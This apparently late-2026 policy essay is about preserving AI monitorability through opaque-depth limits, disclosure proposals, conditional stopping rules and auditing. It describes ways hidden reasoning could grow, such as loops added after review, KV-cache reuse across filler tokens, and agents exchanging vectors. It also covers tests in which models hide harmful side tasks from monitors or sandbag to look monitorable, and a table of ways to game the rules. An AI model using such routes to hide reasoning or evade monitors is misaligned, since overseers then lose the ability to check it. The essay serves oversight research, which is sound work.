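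Irving is right that nobody can currently derive a safe depth from theory, but a limit could still prevent a sudden jump to designs that nobody has experience of monitoring. The September essay's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough for a model to silently work out a robust way of faking tool calls, but that ten or twenty times might be. If so, it makes sense to keep the limit close to today's models. Twice the depth of the deepest open model would be about 34,000 in Redwood's units, and ordinary transformers would take nearly three and a half years to get there at 22% growth a year.

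A model with low depth may also still be able to do a lot without writing out its reasoning. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, gave OpenAI's models long chains of simple arithmetic and told them to write only the answer. Astra handled chains about four times as long as Sol did and seven times as long as GPT-4 did, although OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Baert later found that Astra was sometimes using statistical shortcuts, but it still did about three times as well as the other models on new problems designed to prevent the most obvious ones. The test was informal, but it is a good reason to measure what a model can do as well as how it is built.

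### When depth changes after a review

A depth limit also has to account for Ryan Greenblatt's worry, described earlier, that a developer could add loops to a finished model. Suppose an inspector approves the table's four-loop version of Gemma, which has a depth of 7,720. If the model also works well with 32 loops, its developer can raise the depth to 61,536 without more training. A rule that requires reviews only for new models would miss this change.

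A limit should therefore apply to the largest number of loops that still improves the model. Greenblatt would include loops that become useful after a little extra training. An evaluator could test the model with 2, 4, 8 and 16 loops, retrain it lightly, and test it again. Geiping and colleagues' model rarely ran 64 loops in training but could use them afterwards. Some other looped models, however, become unpredictable when run for more loops than they used in training. A developer that wanted easy approval could choose a design that works only with a small, fixed number of loops.

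Baert describes another way around a limit on loops. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token it processes and can look them up later. In an ordinary model, each layer reads only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so information can't move from late layers to early ones without passing through text. But a looped model can save memory by reusing its storage. If it runs ten loops and has room for the results of only five, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop can read what the sixth loop stored for the previous token.

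Hidden reasoning could then gain five loops with every token. After 1,000 tokens, which could be meaningless filler, it might have passed through about 5,000 loops, although the model never ran more than ten for any one token. Geiping and colleagues describe such memory sharing in their own model. There is no public evidence that Astra uses it, and one commenter thought that OpenAI's other statements ruled it out. A rule can close the loophole by measuring depth over a whole task and requiring developers to disclose how their models store and share information.

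### What Redwood wants companies to report

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks companies to be open about their designs but does not propose limiting them. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Companies can drop a prototype more easily than a finished product, and including prototypes would let outsiders learn about a new architecture before it spread.

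Companies would regularly publish the range of opaque serial depths across these models. They could express each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would reveal less about the design. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, but wouldn't necessarily see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give staff a way to tell the evaluator if the company had lied. Companies would accept this more easily, but it depends on employees who know the true figures being willing to speak up. An evaluator with access to the code could calculate the depths directly.

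They would also publish their evidence about monitorability, and outside experts would review it about every six months. The experts would see the full results and run their own experiments. In one kind of test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete both without a monitor noticing the harmful one. The evaluators begin with a simple instruction, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to hide what it is doing. Without that training, a model might deliberately do a poor job of hiding and so appear easier to monitor than it is.

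Finally, Redwood asks each company to publish a policy on architecture. The company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that such a design was safe, and how much performance it would give up for monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much of its research effort goes into risky designs.

The proposal includes a useful way to separate the effect of a new design from general progress. Suppose that in past models, every two-point gain in overall capability came with a one-point gain on tests without written reasoning. A new model that gains 10 points overall should then gain about 5 on those tests. If it gains 9 on them instead, something about its architecture or training has probably increased hidden reasoning in particular. Companies would need to agree on the tests in advance, since a different set of tasks could give a different trend.

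### Agreements, laws and treaties

Delaney and colleagues describe three ways to stop competition from making models less readable, and the right one depends on how much companies would give up to keep their models readable. If readable models cost only a little more, companies could voluntarily promise one another to keep them. If the difference is larger, a government could require readable reasoning in all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. If companies would respond to such rules by moving their research abroad, governments would need an international agreement.

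The companies' researchers already agree about much of the problem. People on both sides of the dispute about Astra had signed the 2025 position paper on monitorability (TNW, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also recommends that developers create standard monitorability tests and publish the results. But the recommendation isn't binding, and companies don't yet report enough for anyone to compare them. An audit in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed everything the paper recommends.

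In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* (2026). As reported, the agreement would help little with monitorability, because each company would test the other's commercial models through the same kind of interface that customers use. Testers would not have access to internal prototypes and might not see the raw chain of thought.

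The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to regulation, but it is voluntary too. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones in that report mentions architecture or readable reasoning. As of early December, no law or joint industry standard appears to limit opaque depth or set a minimum level of monitorability. An easy first step would be to include such requirements in the auditors' instructions, because the companies have already agreed to be audited.

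International action is further away. In *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, Rai (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI. Opaque serial depth could be one of them. In *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) argues that the loss of readable reasoning gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate. Their hotline lets them report incidents, but neither country can use it to check how the other's models reason. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments build the means of verification now, before they know which kind of agreement they will need.

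### A conditional policy

Under a conditional policy, measurements would determine when a restriction on design should become a restriction on capability. Developers would immediately start funding as much safety research as they could use well. They would also accept a limit on depth before training and a minimum level of monitorability afterwards.

Suppose the limit is twice the depth of the deepest open model in 2026. A developer would calculate the depth of each planned model, including any loops it could add later, and would not train a model that exceeds the limit at or near frontier scale. Researchers could still build small opaque models to test interpretability tools. Delaney and colleagues recommend such research in case readable designs lose out to opaque ones.

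Suppose monitors catch 80% of hidden side tasks in a reference model, and developers agree to stop if the figure falls below a monitorability bar of 70%. A test with 200 harmful runs has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a result of 74% would leave it unclear whether a model had crossed the bar. With 2,000 runs, the margin shrinks to about two points. Evaluators should test the model at the settings people use as well as on long chains of thought, because Astra looked much better on long chains.

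A developer whose model crossed the bar would stop training it and not start a larger one. The developer would keep the model away from sensitive work and look for the cause. If the cause was a training error, the developer could fix it, show that monitors worked again, and continue. If the cause was the model's capability, the developer would have to wait until independent evaluators accepted another way of checking the model, such as an interpretability monitor that did equally well on the same tests.

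The policy's main advantage is that it slows capability progress only when monitorability has fallen and nobody can repair it by other means. That is also when slowing does most to lengthen the readable period.

A developer that advances 15 index points a year but tests only every six months could gain 7.5 points between tests, three-quarters of the distance to the capability limit in the earlier example. It would be safer to test after each fixed increase in training compute or capability, and to start investigating before a model reaches the bar.

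Setting the bar would be politically difficult. If developers set it close to Sol's results, Astra might already fail, and OpenAI would have to stop at once. If they set it below Astra's, they would accept the decline that has already happened. OpenAI has promised to stop accepting degradation at some limit, but the promise doesn't specify that limit.

### Who would measure and enforce it

Outside evaluators are starting to get access that would let them calculate depth directly and track monitorability during training. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). The assessors can see source code, training data and saved copies of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It also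 employs Greenblatt, who helped write Redwood Research's definition of depth before joining METR.

Evaluator independence is a harder problem. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that a group of evaluators has called for a rule against such significant business ties. Companies also still have a lot of control over what evaluators may examine and publish. An evaluator will find it hard to order a stop if it can lose its contract after an unwelcome result.

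Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, proposed a system of private audits in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. To encourage developers to take part voluntarily, the system would give participants some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A certificate could require a depth report and a monitorability test, and a developer that continued past the bar would lose its legal protection.

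That might not be enough if an opaque design offered a very large advantage, because a company could decide that the lead was worth more than the legal protection. A government would then need the power to fine the company or halt its training, and to stop auditors from being lenient to win business. Under a purely voluntary agreement, the main penalty is that rivals also stop complying, which would end the agreement.

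Developers under commercial pressure would also look for ways to pass without becoming easier to monitor.

| Way to game the rules | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Show evaluators a model with few loops and add more later | Count every loop that improves the model, including after light retraining |
| Pass hidden reasoning between tokens through stored results | Measure depth over the whole task |
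| Let agents send one another vectors instead of text | Treat the group as one system, and require disclosure of shared memory |
| Train a readable model on the outputs of an opaque one | Require developers to report the depth of any model they learn from |
| Keep the most opaque model for internal use | Include internal models and prototypes |
| Train the CoT until the monitorability score recovers | Keep some tests secret, and check training logs for pressure on the CoT |

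Depth is an incomplete measure for groups of agents. If two deep models switch from exchanging text to vectors, the longest chain of operations may barely change, but much more of their joint computation becomes hidden. Redwood therefore suggests also measuring the total computation done without readable text.

Pressure on the test score would be the hardest form of gaming to prevent, because a developer can cause it without meaning to. Evaluators can replace the secret tests after each review, but new scores won't be comparable with old ones unless evaluators also run the reference model on the new tests. Developers would need to keep that model available for this after customers stop using it.
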